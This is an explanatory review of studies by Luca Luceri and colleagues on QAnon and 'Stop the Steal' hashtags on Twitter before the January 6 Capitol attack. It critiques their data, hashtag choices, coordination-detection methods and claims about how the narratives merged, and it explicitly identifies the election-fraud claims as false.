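# Luca Luceri's studies of fringe activity and coordination on Twitter before the January 6 Capitol attack

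## The studies, their data and the false claims they followed

Luca Luceri, a researcher at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and at the Swiss university SUPSI, is the last of six authors of a study of Twitter in the seven months before supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. In *Tracking Fringe and Coordinated Activity on Twitter*, Vishnuprasad, Nogara and colleagues (2024) asked whether users had artificially amplified conspiracy theories about the election, who those users were, which stories they pushed, and how the theories related to one another as the attack approached. They found that accounts that mostly promoted claims of voter fraud had amplified those claims through very fast retweets and near-identical posts. Hashtags of the QAnon conspiracy theory circulated well before the vote, while election-fraud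 hashtags rose sharply around election day. The two groups of hashtags overlapped but remained distinct.

Vishnuprasad and colleagues posted a preprint of the paper, here called the Capitol study, on February 9, 2023, revised it that July, and published the final version on May 28, 2024 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM). The first author's full name is Padinjaredath Suresh Vishnuprasad, which is why some papers cite the preprint as "Suresh et al." In the preprint's abstract, Vishnuprasad and colleagues wrote that the manipulation "went likely undetected by Twitter," but they dropped that clause from the published abstract.

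Two related papers deal with QAnon and Twitter's attempts to contain it. *Characterizing Online Engagement with Disinformation and Conspiracies*, by Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (ICWSM 2022), examined who engaged with unreliable tweets before the election and how QAnon accounts adapted to Twitter's restrictions. Luceri was not involved in that paper. *Identifying and Characterizing Behavioral Classes of Radicalization within the QAnon Conspiracy*, by Wang, Luceri and colleagues (ICWSM 2023), sorted users by how they engaged with QAnon. Both papers used the same 242,087,331 tweets from 10,392,492 accounts, posted between June 20 and September 6, 2020. Only the Capitol study, which runs from July 2020 to January 2021, has data on election day and what followed.

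Luceri, Cresci and Giordano, who all worked on the Capitol study, had already written about the subject in *Social media against society* (2021), a chapter in the book *The Internet and the 2020 Campaign*. The Capitol study draws on that chapter for its history of the "Stop the Steal" movement and its choice of hashtags.

### July 2020 to January 2021

- On July 21, 2020 Twitter announced measures against QAnon. According to Sharma and colleagues, it took down more than 7,000 accounts for spam, ban evasion and the running of multiple accounts. It also barred QAnon terms from trending topics and search, and limited some 150,000 further accounts. Wang and colleagues add that some QAnon influencers had complained of limits earlier in July.
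- On November 3 the country voted, and Trump lost to Joe Biden. Defense One (2020), drawing on the analytics firm Zignal Labs, reported that the #stopthesteal claim took only minutes to spike that day.
- In the weeks that followed, Trump and his allies alleged fraud on television, online and in court. Supporters protested outside the elections department of Maricopa County, Arizona, chanting "Stop the steal!" Trump later called people to Washington for January 6 with a tweet that ended "Be there, will be wild!"
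- On January 6, 2021 Congress met to certify the result. *Online Emotions During the Storming of the U.S. Capitol*, a 2022 study of the social network Parler, has protesters setting off for the Capitol at 11:00 a.m., rioters inside the building at 2:15 p.m., Twitter blocking Trump's account at 7:00 p.m. and the building secure at 7:30 p.m. Five people died, by the Capitol study's count.
- Later that month Twitter removed QAnon accounts on a large scale. *Rise of QAnon* (2021) notes that many of those accounts' tweets vanished permanently.

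### QAnon and the stolen-election claims

QAnon formed around messages that one or more anonymous writers signed "Q". *Who could be behind QAnon?* (2023) dates the first message, posted on the imageboard 4chan, to October 2017. Q posed as a government official with a high security clearance. Followers came to believe the baseless claims that Satan-worshiping pedophiles controlled American politics and media and that Trump was secretly fighting them.

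QAnon absorbed other stories, including Pizzagate, an accusation from the 2016 election that Hillary Clinton ran a child sex ring, and Obamagate, an accusation that Barack Obama spied on Trump. By 2020 QAnon had entered electoral politics. Wang and colleagues cite a count of 106 congressional candidates who had endorsed its ideas that year, two of whom won House seats. At least 34 QAnon followers took part in the Capitol attack.

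The election claims were separate stories, but all held that Trump had won and that someone had stolen his victory. Vishnuprasad and colleagues describe the main ones in an appendix. "Stop the Steal" was the umbrella slogan and gave its name to a movement. The Dominion theory held that Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, had deleted millions of Trump votes. According to the "Hammer and Scorecard" theory, a program called Hammer broke into secure networks while another, Scorecard, altered the vote totals. Sharpiegate was the claim that officials in conservative precincts handed out felt-tip pens that made ballots unreadable.

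These claims were false. Trump tweeted that Dominion had deleted 2.7 million of his votes nationwide. PolitiFact traced the number to a pro-Trump website that cited the polling firm Edison Research, but Edison said it had found no evidence of fraud. On November 12, federal and state election officials issued a joint statement calling the election "the most secure in American history" and reporting no evidence that any voting system had deleted or changed votes. Dominion's *Complaint* (2021) against the broadcaster Newsmax quotes this statement.

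Hand counts of the paper ballots are stronger evidence than any official's assurance. In a separate complaint, against Fox News, Dominion (2021) recounts that Georgia completed a hand count of every ballot in the state on November 19. A hand count does not rely on the suspected software, so if machines had switched or deleted votes on a large scale, the two tallies would have differed. Georgia's Republican secretary of state reported that the hand count confirmed the result. In Maricopa County, where the Sharpiegate protesters had gathered, the Republican chairman of the county board said that a hand-count audit had shown that the machines' count was accurate. Dominion had an obvious interest in assembling this record, but the statements in it are public, and several come from officials of Trump's party.

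### The tweets

All three papers start from the same collection of election tweets, which Chen, Deb and Ferrara (2020) described in *#Election2020*. They had been gathering tweets since May 20, 2019 through Twitter's streaming API, which lets a program receive tweets as people post them. It gave them roughly 1% of all tweets, and they kept those that mentioned one of the candidates' accounts on their list or contained one of their keywords.

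The keyword list changed during collection. In the sample of keywords that Chen and colleagues published, the terms tracked from June 2020 are "ballot" and variants of "mail-in". Tracking of the candidates' names, "trump" and "MAGA" began on September 12 and 13. A tweet that said "Trump" and a QAnon slogan, but tagged no candidate's account and contained no ballot term, could therefore be missed in August but collected in October. The Capitol study covers periods before and after this change, so any rise in raw numbers between summer and autumn may be partly due to the added keywords.

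Twitter's rules allowed the collectors to publish only the ID number of each tweet. Anyone else who wanted the text, author and time had to use the IDs to download the tweets from Twitter again, which researchers call rehydration. This method cannot recover tweets that users have deleted or tweets from accounts that Twitter has suspended.

In the revised preprint, Vishnuprasad and colleagues report a dataset of about 568 million tweets after rehydration. Retweets made up 52% of it, replies 19%, original tweets 16% and quotes (retweets with a comment added) 13%. They recovered 51.72% of what Chen and colleagues had collected for those months, which puts the full collection at around 1.1 billion tweets. Vishnuprasad and colleagues suspect that most of the missing tweets disappeared through deletion or Twitter's action against QAnon, so the gap is probably widest in the material they were looking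 for.

The two QAnon papers seem to have avoided this loss, presumably because they use the tweets as Twitter first delivered them. Emilio Ferrara, an author of both, helped build the collection, and the papers' 242 million tweets slightly exceed the 240 million IDs in its first public release for the same dates.

Researchers can no longer repeat these studies in the same way. They lost access to Twitter's API after Elon Musk took over the company, as Jackson, Hendrix and Bernard (2024) note in *The Science of Social Media's Role in January 6*, a review of more than 280 analyses. Balasubramanian, Zou and colleagues (2024), including Luceri and Ferrara, wrote their own scraper for the 2024 election and gathered 22 million posts from May to July of that year, as described in *A Public Dataset Tracking Social Media Discourse*.

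### Nineteen hashtags

In the Capitol study, Vishnuprasad and colleagues used a list of 19 "fringe hashtags" to identify the conspiratorial tweets among these 568 million. They counted a tweet as fringe if it contained at least one of those hashtags.

| Group | Hashtags |
|---|---|
| US election | #stopthesteal, #dominion, #dominionsoftware, #hammerandscorecard, #hammer, #scorecard, #sharpiegate, #qsnatch, #dobbs |
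| QAnon | #qanon, #qarmy, #wwg1wga, #thegreatawakening, #taketheoath, #pizzagate, #obamagate, #projectveritas, #civilwar |
| COVID-19 | #plandemic |

The hashtag #wwg1wga abbreviates the QAnon motto "Where we go one, we go all", and #taketheoath invited followers to pledge themselves as "digital soldiers". #qsnatch referred to malware that was supposedly stealing the election in several states. #plandemic referred to the theory that drug companies and Bill Gates had staged the pandemic. #stopthesteal and #dobbs were by far the most shared, followed by #obamagate.

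A hashtag list is simple to apply, and anyone with the tweets can check the result. But it misses many relevant tweets, such as one that says Dominion deleted votes but has no hashtag. *Analyzing voter behavior on social media during the 2020 US presidential election*, which used tweets from the same collection for September and October 2020, found hashtags in only 22% of them.

The opposite error is to count people who used a tag to mock it. To measure how common this was for QAnon terms, Sharma and colleagues found 92,065 accounts that had written such terms in their own posts, and estimated each account's politics from the news outlets it shared and the accounts it retweeted. They then read the tweets of 100 randomly chosen accounts classed as left-leaning. Seventy-nine were opposing, ridiculing, discussing or tagging the movement, and two were using a hashtag for something unrelated.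 The other 19 were promoters whose politics the method had got wrong. In a matching sample of 100 right-leaning accounts, all were promoters. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only right-leaning accounts in their QAnon group, accepting that this would exclude some believers.

The Capitol study labels users instead of filtering tweets this way. It does so with the help of an earlier dataset by Abilov and colleagues (2021), which divides accounts into promoters and detractors of the voter-fraud claims. The labels cover 63.25% of users, and 18.5% of the labeled users are detractors.

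That figure may understate the critics' share. Vishnuprasad and colleagues place 45.17% of the unlabeled users in the detractors' part of the retweet network. If the percentages all refer to the same set of users, detractors and these neighbors make up about 28% of all users in the data. Retweeting among critics does not prove that a user was a critic, but clearly not all users of fringe hashtags were believers.

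#dobbs raises a different difficulty, since it is simply a man's name. Lou Dobbs hosted a program on Fox Business and championed the fraud claims. Dominion lists broadcasts in November 2020 on which Dobbs gave the lawyer Sidney Powell airtime to allege vote-rigging, and says that Fox republished the claims on Dobbs's Twitter feed. So there is good reason to expect election falsehoods under the tag. But Dobbs also talked about other things, and the study gives no breakdown of #dobbs tweets by subject. A good deal hangs on whether @LouDobbs routinely added #dobbs to its own posts, which remains unconfirmed. If it did, every plain retweet of the account would carry the tag and count as fringe, whatever the post was about. For the second most common hashtag on the list, that could be a lot of tweets.

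#civilwar sits oddly in the QAnon group. In their appendix Vishnuprasad and colleagues explain it as a call for a second American civil war, one often associated with white supremacist movements, and nothing in that description involves Q. The words are ordinary ones too: a user who feared a civil war, or who was writing about the one of the 1860s, might well have used the same tag. Its place in the table is no evidence that QAnon followers were behind it.

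Other entries are doubtful too. The authors define the QAnon group as hashtags that QAnon originated and spread, but Pizzagate is older than Q's first message, Obamagate began as an accusation by Trump, and Project Veritas is an activist organization. They also call Hammer and Scorecard a QAnon theory from 2017, yet put it in the election group. The groups are best read as a rough sorting by subject.

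Hashtags also provide little evidence of how individuals' beliefs changed. The study dates the hashtags and maps the links between them, but it does not follow people from one hashtag to another. Jackson and colleagues overstate its findings when they say it found that many election deniers had been QAnon adherents before "Stop the Steal" emerged.

Finally, the authors chose their 19 hashtags after the attack, drawing on earlier analyses of the same tweets and on accounts of the attack. These sources included Luceri's book chapter and the Election Integrity Partnership's *EIP Final Report*, in which a coalition of researchers called January 6 "the culmination of months of online mis- and disinformation". This is a sensible way to reconstruct how known stories spread, but it doesn't test early warning, because hashtags that looked just as alarming in August and led to nothing were unlikely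 to make the list. Such a test would have to fix the list in the summer of 2020, using what observers knew then, and count false alarms as well as correct warnings.

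## Coordination: fast retweets and near-identical posts

The hashtags show which stories people shared, but not whether users worked together to make those stories look more popular than they were. People rarely tweet about such arrangements, so researchers infer coordination from accounts that act more alike, or in quicker succession, than independent people plausibly would. Vishnuprasad and colleagues looked for rapid retweets, made within a minute of the original post, and copypasta tweets, which nearly repeat another tweet's text. Rapid retweets can boost a chosen author's messages, and copypasta tweets can make one opinion look like the opinion of many.

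They adapted both methods from *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer, 2020), a study of a campaign by Russia and its allies against a volunteer rescue organization in the Syrian civil war.

### How the methods work

To build the rapid-retweet network, Vishnuprasad and colleagues used plain retweets and excluded quote tweets, since people also quote a post to attack it. They kept retweets made within 60 seconds of the original and drew a link from each retweeter to the author, weighted by the number of rapid retweets. They deleted links with a weight of one to guard against chance, so a retweeter had to be that fast with the same author at least twice in seven months. They also tried a 30-second window to see how much the results depended on the cutoff.

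For the copypasta network they used text that people had written themselves: original tweets, replies and quotes. Comparing every possible pair would have taken far too much computing, so they sorted the tweets by time and compared only near neighbors, inside a window of ten tweets that slides along the sequence. Each pair gets a Ratcliff/Obershelp score:

similarity = 2K / (|S1| + |S2|)

Here |S1| and |S2| are the lengths of the two texts in characters, and K is the number of characters that match. To find K, the algorithm takes the longest run of characters that occurs in both texts, then repeats the search in the text to the left and right of that run until nothing more matches. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

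For example, "stop the count now" has 18 characters, counting spaces, and "stop the count" has 14. The longer text contains all of the shorter one, so K is 14 and the score is 28/32, or 0.875. Vishnuprasad and colleagues linked two tweets if their score was above 0.7, so these two would count as copypasta.

Vishnuprasad and colleagues chose the 0.7 cutoff from the distribution of similarity scores. Pacheco and colleagues had found that pairs of tweets became rarer as similarity rose to about 0.7, then more common again, and Vishnuprasad and colleagues saw a similar second rise in their own scores. The cutoff works well for long tweets, because two people are unlikely to write 200 nearly identical characters by accident, but short texts pass it much more easily. "Stop the steal" and "stop the count" are different slogans, but the method would treat one as a copy of the other. They share the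 first nine characters and a "t" in the last word, so 20 of their 28 combined characters match, which gives a score of 0.71. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) used a 0.7 threshold with another similarity measure, after excluding texts of fewer than four words because short texts gave unreliable scores.

### What users amplified

The rapid retweets form stars, each with one account in the middle and many others retweeting it. Vishnuprasad and colleagues inspected the central accounts by hand and found some with millions of followers. They included the Republican politicians Kelli Ward and Ed Martin, the right-wing outlet RSB Network, Lou Dobbs, and Tom Fitton, who ran the activist group Judicial Watch. The most common hashtag in these retweets was #stopthesteal, at 43.08%, followed by #dobbs at 31.4%, #obamagate at 14.12% and #qanon at 3.6%.

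In the copypasta network, #stopthesteal was far more dominant, at 76.25%. Vishnuprasad and colleagues read the largest clusters and found many calls to action. Some posts called for marches, in-person rallies and "tweet-storms", in which many users post at once. Others sought donations, promoted petitions and legal challenges, or urged readers to contact Republican representatives. A high share of the copies were quotes, and only a small share were original tweets.

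Hashtags are a crude guide to content, so the study also used story labels from *Repeat Spreaders and Election Delegitimization* (Kennedy, Wack and colleagues, 2022). Kennedy and colleagues had collected reports of misinformation from September through November 2020 and linked tweets to 456 stories, 307 of which cast doubt on the election's legitimacy. Some linked tweets ask questions or make corrections, so a linked tweet isn't necessarily false. The labels cover only 21.48% of the Capitol study's tweets, and none from the last weeks before the attack.

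Vishnuprasad and colleagues counted 15,285 rapid retweets about "Stop the Steal", 8,663 about the Dominion theory and 1,111 about Hammer and Scorecard. "Stop the Steal" made up 61% of these retweets, only a little more than its share of about 54% among all labeled tweets on the same three stories. Among the copied posts, it made up 83% of the tweets with misleading claims, well above its share in the data as a whole.

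Only 48 accounts appear in both networks. Vishnuprasad and colleagues conclude that different groups of users behaved in different ways, which seems right. The small overlap is evidence against a single set of accounts doing both the fast retweeting and the near-identical posting, but it doesn't rule out an organizer who divided the work. It could also plausibly arise because some people prefer to retweet and others to write.

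### Who counted as a promoter

According to Vishnuprasad and colleagues, promoters of the voter-fraud claims were 81.5% of all labeled users in the data, 83% of users in the rapid-retweet network and 95% of those who spread copypasta tweets. Detractors were 18.5% of labeled users, 17% of rapid retweeters and 5% of copiers. A promoter was therefore about 1.1 times as likely as a detractor to be in the rapid-retweet network, and about four times as likely to be among the copiers. Only the difference in copying clearly stands out. Detractors who used these hashtags seem to have made rapid retweets at almost the same rate as promoters.

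This comparison assumes that all three percentages are shares of labeled users. If the 83% and 95% were shares of all users in each network, including unlabeled ones, the right baseline would be about 52%, and both figures would be well above it. The first reading is more natural, but the wording allows either.

The source of the labels matters even more. For *VoterFraud2020*, Abilov, Hua and colleagues (2021) collected 7.6 million tweets and 25.6 million retweets about voter fraud between October 23 and December 16, 2020. They built a network of who had retweeted whom and ran Infomap, an algorithm that finds groups within which retweets tend to circulate. It found five large communities. After examining the leading accounts in each, they judged that one community, with 860,976 users, mostly disputed the fraud claims, and that the other four, with a combined 837,238 users, mostly promoted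 them. Each user got their community's label, regardless of what they had written.

Abilov and colleagues formed the communities from retweets alone, then used shared links to check each side's political leaning. Vishnuprasad and colleagues incorrectly describe the communities as the product of shared links, images and videos.

This makes the argument from the rapid-retweet network partly circular. Someone who repeatedly retweeted Dobbs and Fitton would probably be placed in a promoter community for that reason, so a cluster of promoters around them reflects the same retweeting that produced the labels. The copypasta result is less circular because text similarity played no part in the labels, which makes it better evidence that people on the fraud-claim side behaved differently.

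### From coordination to inauthenticity

Coordination and inauthenticity are separate things. Facebook popularized the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018 and defined it as groups working together "to mislead others on who they are or what they are doing". In their survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2024) trace how the platforms later widened their rules. In 2021 Facebook added "coordinated social harm", which covers networks of mostly authentic users who organize to break its policies and cause harm. A harmful campaign may therefore consist of real people who post under their own names. Fans and protesters also coordinate regularly without causing harm.

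Vishnuprasad and colleagues accept this distinction. In support, they cite another paper Cresci co-wrote, *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020), which measured degrees of coordination instead of sorting users into coordinated and uncoordinated. But they argue that the coordination they found was malicious and inauthentic, and that its purpose was to misinform, because the 19 hashtags endorse disproved theories.

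The falsity of the hashtags doesn't show that the accounts were inauthentic, because people can believe a false claim and repeat it without hiding anything. Many people did distrust the election result. Abilov and colleagues cite a finding that 34% of Americans did not trust it in December 2020. Showing inauthenticity would require evidence about the accounts, such as one person running several of them.

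Pacheco and colleagues drew more cautious conclusions from a stricter test. Their window for rapid retweets was ten seconds, compared with one minute in the Capitol study. Most of the accounts they found retweeted Reuters, RT Arabic and other popular news outlets almost instantly. They suspected automation, but thought the accounts were probably acting independently, to gain followers by sharing popular news. They wrote that the accounts' coordination "cannot be proven".

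A 60-second window can catch many fans who aren't coordinating. Suppose an author has 1,000 posts in the data, and a devoted fan happens to see and retweet 1 in 200 of them within a minute. That fan would make five rapid retweets on average, and the filter requires two. If the rapid retweets occur at random, about 96% of such fans would pass the filter. A popular author with thousands of these fans would be at the center of a large star in the network, even though the fans had never been in contact with each other.

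Vishnuprasad and colleagues defend their reading by noting that the stars persist when the window shrinks to 30 seconds, but the star in the example would persist too. If the fan's five retweets are spread evenly over the minute, an average of 2.5 fall in the first half, and about 71% of the fans would still pass. At ten seconds only about 20% would pass, and probably fewer, since people need a moment to read. A ten-second window would be a better test, but the Capitol study doesn't report one.

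Their case is stronger for copied text. They found fewer near-copies in a random sample of tweets without fringe hashtags, so copying was more typical of fringe tweets than of election talk in general. Some of the gap may come from the choice of comparison, because a random sample covers many subjects, while fringe tweets share a few subjects and a short list of hashtags. Two users who each quote a post and add little more than "#StopTheSteal" will match almost perfectly. Tweets with another campaign's slogan would have been a fairer comparison. But these objections don't easily explain why promoters were so much more likely than detractors to post copies when both groups used the same list of hashtags.

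People can also produce identical text without meaning to. Pacheco and colleagues warned about the share buttons on news sites, which fill in a ready-made tweet. In the one case they checked, a *New York Times* headline, the button had produced eight tweets in more than 16 hours, no two of them in the same minute. Accounts that used an automation service had posted three times as many within one minute. The Capitol study is more exposed to this problem in one respect, because it compares tweets that are close together in sequence and describes no ten-second limit. Petition and fundraising pages often have share buttons too. But a share button normally creates an original tweet, and most of the copies were quotes and replies.

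The copied posts' calls to march and donate also fit more than one explanation. Tweet-storms are coordinated by design. An organizer circulates a text and a time, often openly, and supporters paste the text. The calls are good evidence that people were mobilizing under #stopthesteal, and most of those people may have been who they appeared to be.

Vishnuprasad and colleagues did not look for bots or state-sponsored operators, though they suggest that automated accounts might explain why so many copies were replies and quotes. *Multifaceted online coordinated behavior in the 2020 US presidential election* (Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues, 2024) found heavy use of automation in far-right foreign influence communities and in conspiratorial ones. This makes automation plausible for some of the Capitol study's accounts, but does not identify any that were automated. Automation would not rule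 out human involvement, since *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) found likely bots and humans working together in the same campaigns.

Vishnuprasad and colleagues call their findings a lower bound on coordinated inauthentic activity because so many tweets had disappeared before they could download them. The missing tweets may well have included the worst offenders. But their count may also include many ordinary fans, so it may not be a lower bound.

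### How later research handles chance

Pacheco and colleagues ended their paper by calling for null models, which estimate how similar accounts would be if they acted independently. Researchers, including Luceri, have since built several. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, show that a fixed similarity threshold misleads because the more two accounts post, the more they overlap by chance. In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

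Popular posts can also make accounts look coordinated, because many people react to them at once. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) account for this in one of their four null models, which gives each account random action times drawn from all the accounts that acted on the same item. A rush of retweets just after a famous person posts then counts as normal, and only accounts that are more closely synchronized than the crowd look suspicious. They also used 26 known influence operations to test whether dense clusters are a good sign of coordination. Their search methods found dense groups almost every time, even when the groups were not the accounts behind the operation, so a dense cluster is weak evidence of coordination by itself.

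In *Coordinating Narratives and the Capitol Riots on Parler*, Ng, Cruickshank and Carley (2021) found clusters of users posting similar texts that disputed the electoral vote count. They kept only links more than one standard deviation above the average, instead of using a fixed threshold. This cutoff adapts to the data, but some links will nearly always exceed it, even among users with no connection to one another.

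Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their null model ignores topics and communities, so people with a shared interest can still look coordinated. A study of Trump supporters after the election would need to avoid that mistake, and a control group helps. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025), with Luceri as last author, revisited a claim that the influence operations of thirteen states had been working together. It compared the operations' accounts with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time, using a ten-second window for fast retweets. Some pairs of states, such as Qatar with Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, had looked suspicious in the raw totals, but no pair was statistically significant against the control group. The equivalent for the Capitol study would be to compare the stars around Dobbs and Fitton with those around Democratic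 politicians with similar followings.

Luceri's TikTok study goes furthest toward separating inauthentic accounts from merely similar ones. In it, Luceri and colleagues write that coordination is "not inherently malicious" and becomes a problem when it is deceptive. They kept only the most central accounts in each similarity network and inspected them for signs of deception. One group of 68 accounts used identical sequences of hashtags, had usernames that began with the same candidate's name, and posted one after another less than five minutes apart. All its videos had the same watermark. Another group were committed partisans who kept replying to opponents with political videos. Their posts weren't synchronized and their profiles didn't notably overlap, and Luceri and colleagues did not count them as a coordinated operation. In the Capitol study, Vishnuprasad and colleagues inspected the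 accounts at the center of the stars and the texts of the copied posts, but they report no such check on the retweeters.

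## How the election-fraud and QAnon hashtags were connected

Fast retweets and copied posts show how users spread a story, but not how stories relate to each other. To study those relationships, Vishnuprasad and colleagues built Hashtag Temporal Evolution Mapping (HTEMap), which links hashtags through the tweets that contain them.

### How HTEMap works

HTEMap extends a method by Sato and colleagues (2021). It has four steps:

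1. For each of the 19 fringe hashtags, Vishnuprasad and colleagues gathered every tweet that contained it and sorted the tweets by date.
2. They turned each tweet into a vector, a list of 19 numbers that count how often each fringe hashtag occurs in it. They then compared every pair of tweets in the set by cosine similarity.
3. They linked each tweet to the most similar older one, with an arrow from the older to the newer. This gave them a branching tree for each hashtag.
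4. They merged the 19 trees and connected every tweet to the hashtags in it. From this they derived a network of hashtags alone, in which a link is stronger the more often two hashtags occur together.

The formula for cosine similarity is:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths, each the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 0 if two tweets share no fringe hashtags and 1 if they have the same ones in the same proportions.

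For example, a new tweet with #stopthesteal and #dominion has a vector of two 1s and seventeen 0s, so the vector's length is √2, or about 1.41. An older tweet with only #stopthesteal has a vector of length 1 and shares one hashtag with the new tweet, so the pair scores 1/(1.41 × 1), or 0.71. An older tweet with #stopthesteal and #qanon also shares one hashtag, but its vector has length 1.41, so that pair scores 1/(1.41 × 1.41), or 0.5. If these were the only older tweets, HTEMap would link the new tweet to the one with only #stopthesteal.

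Only hashtags affect the score, unlike in the search for copypasta, where the rest of the text matters. "They stole it #stopthesteal" and "Nobody stole anything #stopthesteal" are therefore a perfect match. The arrows run from older tweets to newer ones with similar hashtags, even if the later author never saw the earlier tweet, so they don't show influence.

Vishnuprasad and colleagues don't explain how they broke ties between equally good matches. There must have been many ties, because a tweet whose only fringe hashtag is #stopthesteal perfectly matches every earlier tweet of that kind. They also write that the shape of the trees affects the links between hashtags, but give no formula for this. Hashtag networks are usually built by counting the tweets that contain both hashtags in a pair, and the shape of the trees wouldn't change that count, so it is hard to tell how much HTEMap adds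 to it.

### Two groups and the hashtags between them

Vishnuprasad and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm, which finds groups with more internal links than chance would produce, on the finished network. The two groups it found matched their own election and QAnon categories almost exactly. #plandemic, the only COVID-19 hashtag on the list, fell in the QAnon group. Hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar hashtags first and then progressively less similar ones, produced the same two groups. #stopthesteal and #dominion were one of the most similar pairs.

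The match between the groups and the categories is meaningful because users could have mixed the hashtags more freely than they did. The number of groups is less informative, since 18 of the 19 hashtags already came from two subjects and the one COVID-19 hashtag, #plandemic, could hardly form a group by itself. *A network-based approach to QAnon user dynamics and topic diversity* (2021) supports grouping #plandemic with QAnon. Its map of 50 popular hashtags from the pandemic also has #plandemic in a QAnon cluster, along with #pizzagate and #obamagate.

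The hashtags with the highest eigenvector centrality were #qanon, #wwg1wga, #stopthesteal and #dominion. This measure gives a hashtag a high score if it has strong links to other high-scoring hashtags. Vishnuprasad and colleagues single out #dobbs and #civilwar as bridges between the two groups.

Both bridges could have formed with little contact between QAnon and the election claims. For example, a Lou Dobbs fan who tweeted #dobbs with #obamagate (which the study grouped with the QAnon hashtags) in the summer and with #stopthesteal in November would have helped connect the groups without ever mentioning Q.

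The timing of #civilwar fits anger about the election at least as well as it fits QAnon. According to the Election Integrity Partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), use of the hashtag on Twitter grew significantly between November 1 and 5, and calls for civil war increased as results favoring Biden came in. Vishnuprasad and colleagues nevertheless write that the hashtag's connection with QAnon theories "further confirms" QAnon's involvement in the organized violence behind the Capitol attack. The hashtag's appearance beside #qanon can't confirm that involvement, and the participation of QAnon followers in the attack is much better evidence of it.

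### What the dates show

To show timing in the network, Vishnuprasad and colleagues labeled each hashtag with the median date of its tweets. The QAnon hashtags had much earlier median dates than the election hashtags, almost all of which began spreading rapidly around November 3.

The median date of a hashtag's tweets doesn't show when people began using it. The political strategist Roger Stone launched a "Stop the Steal" movement in 2016. On September 22, 2020, Ali Alexander, who later helped organize the movement of that name, used #StopTheSteal to call for protests over extended deadlines for mail-in ballots. The Election Integrity Partnership describes the hashtag's use before election day as sporadic, so the much larger number of tweets after the vote would put the median in November.

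A hashtag can have an early median date without having faded. If people had used a hashtag at a constant rate from July 1 to January 6, its median date would fall in early October. The QAnon hashtags could have earlier median dates than the election hashtags largely because people used them throughout the period. Some of their growth also came before the study's data begin. In the pandemic hashtag study, #WWG1WGA, #QARMY and similar hashtags had the most connections to other hashtags in April and May 2020.

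The order was also partly inevitable because some claims depended on election-day events. People could not claim that felt-tip pens had spoiled ballots until voters had used them. Mentions of Dominion rose sharply after election-day glitches delayed voting in two Georgia counties and people blamed the company's software.

The added search keywords, at least, don't explain why QAnon came first. Tracking "trump" and "MAGA" from September should have brought in more QAnon tweets from the autumn and made the QAnon medians later, but they were still early.

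### What "coalesced" can mean

Vishnuprasad and colleagues write in the published abstract that fringe theories "eventually coalesced into the rhetoric of a stolen election", alongside QAnon-related narratives. In the revised preprint, they write in the introduction that the theories formed "two distinct, yet interlaced, meta-narratives", and in the conclusion that the QAnon theories "quickly evolved into election fraud conspiracies after the polling". The last two descriptions conflict, because the QAnon theories could not have both remained distinct from the election-fraud theories and turned into them.

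"Coalesced" could mean any of three things:

- **Hashtags appeared together.** The network is direct evidence of this. The links were denser within each group than between them, so "distinct, yet interlaced" is a fair description.
- **One topic followed another.** The median dates support this, with the caveat that QAnon hashtags may have stayed in steady use while the election hashtags surged past them.
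- **The same people moved from QAnon to election denial.** HTEMap has no bearing on this, because its vectors and trees contain no information about who wrote the tweets.

Suppose 1,000 people tweet #qanon in August and 1,000 people tweet #stopthesteal in November. HTEMap would produce the same network whether these were the same people or the August group had gone quiet and the November group were all newcomers, because the hashtags and dates would be identical.

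Hammer and Scorecard is the most promising example of a QAnon theory that became an election theory. QAnon followers may well have adopted the story, but they don't seem to have started it. Vishnuprasad and colleagues date it to QAnon in 2017, while the Election Integrity Partnership traces it to a little-known conservative blog that published it that year. The underlying claims came from Dennis Montgomery, a contractor who said he had built the system. He had been making such claims since 2013, four years before Q's first message.

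The Partnership documents a merger between two of the election theories. On November 6 Sidney Powell went on Dobbs's program and blamed Hammer and Scorecard for a counting error in Michigan, which others had been blaming on Dominion's software. State officials said the miscount was a human error that the county had quickly corrected. Until then the two theories had circulated largely apart. After the broadcast people combined them, and mentions of Hammer and Scorecard soon dropped sharply while the Dominion theory kept spreading. This evidence of a merger is much more specific than anything the hashtag network can show, because it includes a date, a speaker and a change in the story.

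### From hashtags to people

The QAnon hashtags appeared before the election hashtags, and the two groups were connected. In their review for Tech Policy Press, Jackson and colleagues overstated the study as showing that many election deniers had first been QAnon adherents. The order of the hashtags and the connections between them don't show what any election denier had believed in the summer.

The claim could still be true. The Partnership reports that #Dominion appeared in one of every seven tweets from QAnon accounts, so QAnon accounts clearly took up the election claims. But that figure doesn't show where election deniers came from. If 50,000 QAnon accounts all joined a movement of a million, they would make up only 5% of it. Jackson and colleagues also cite research by the political scientist Robert Pape suggesting that QAnon adherence strongly predicts election denial. This is better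 evidence because it concerns individuals, but a correlation doesn't show which belief came first.

If most election deniers had come through QAnon, removing QAnon accounts in the summer might have done a lot to weaken "Stop the Steal". Otherwise, the movement would have had plenty of supporters anyway. This difference matters for policy, and an earlier version of the review appeared in a report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) that ends with recommendations for industry and government.

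### Did the study confirm the Partnership's report?

Vishnuprasad and colleagues write that their results "experimentally confirm" the Partnership's findings, but they observed existing tweets and did not run an experiment. The confirmation is also weaker than it sounds, because the Partnership's report was one of the sources they used to choose the hashtags. They picked hashtags that the Partnership had described as prominent after the election, so they were likely to find the same thing.

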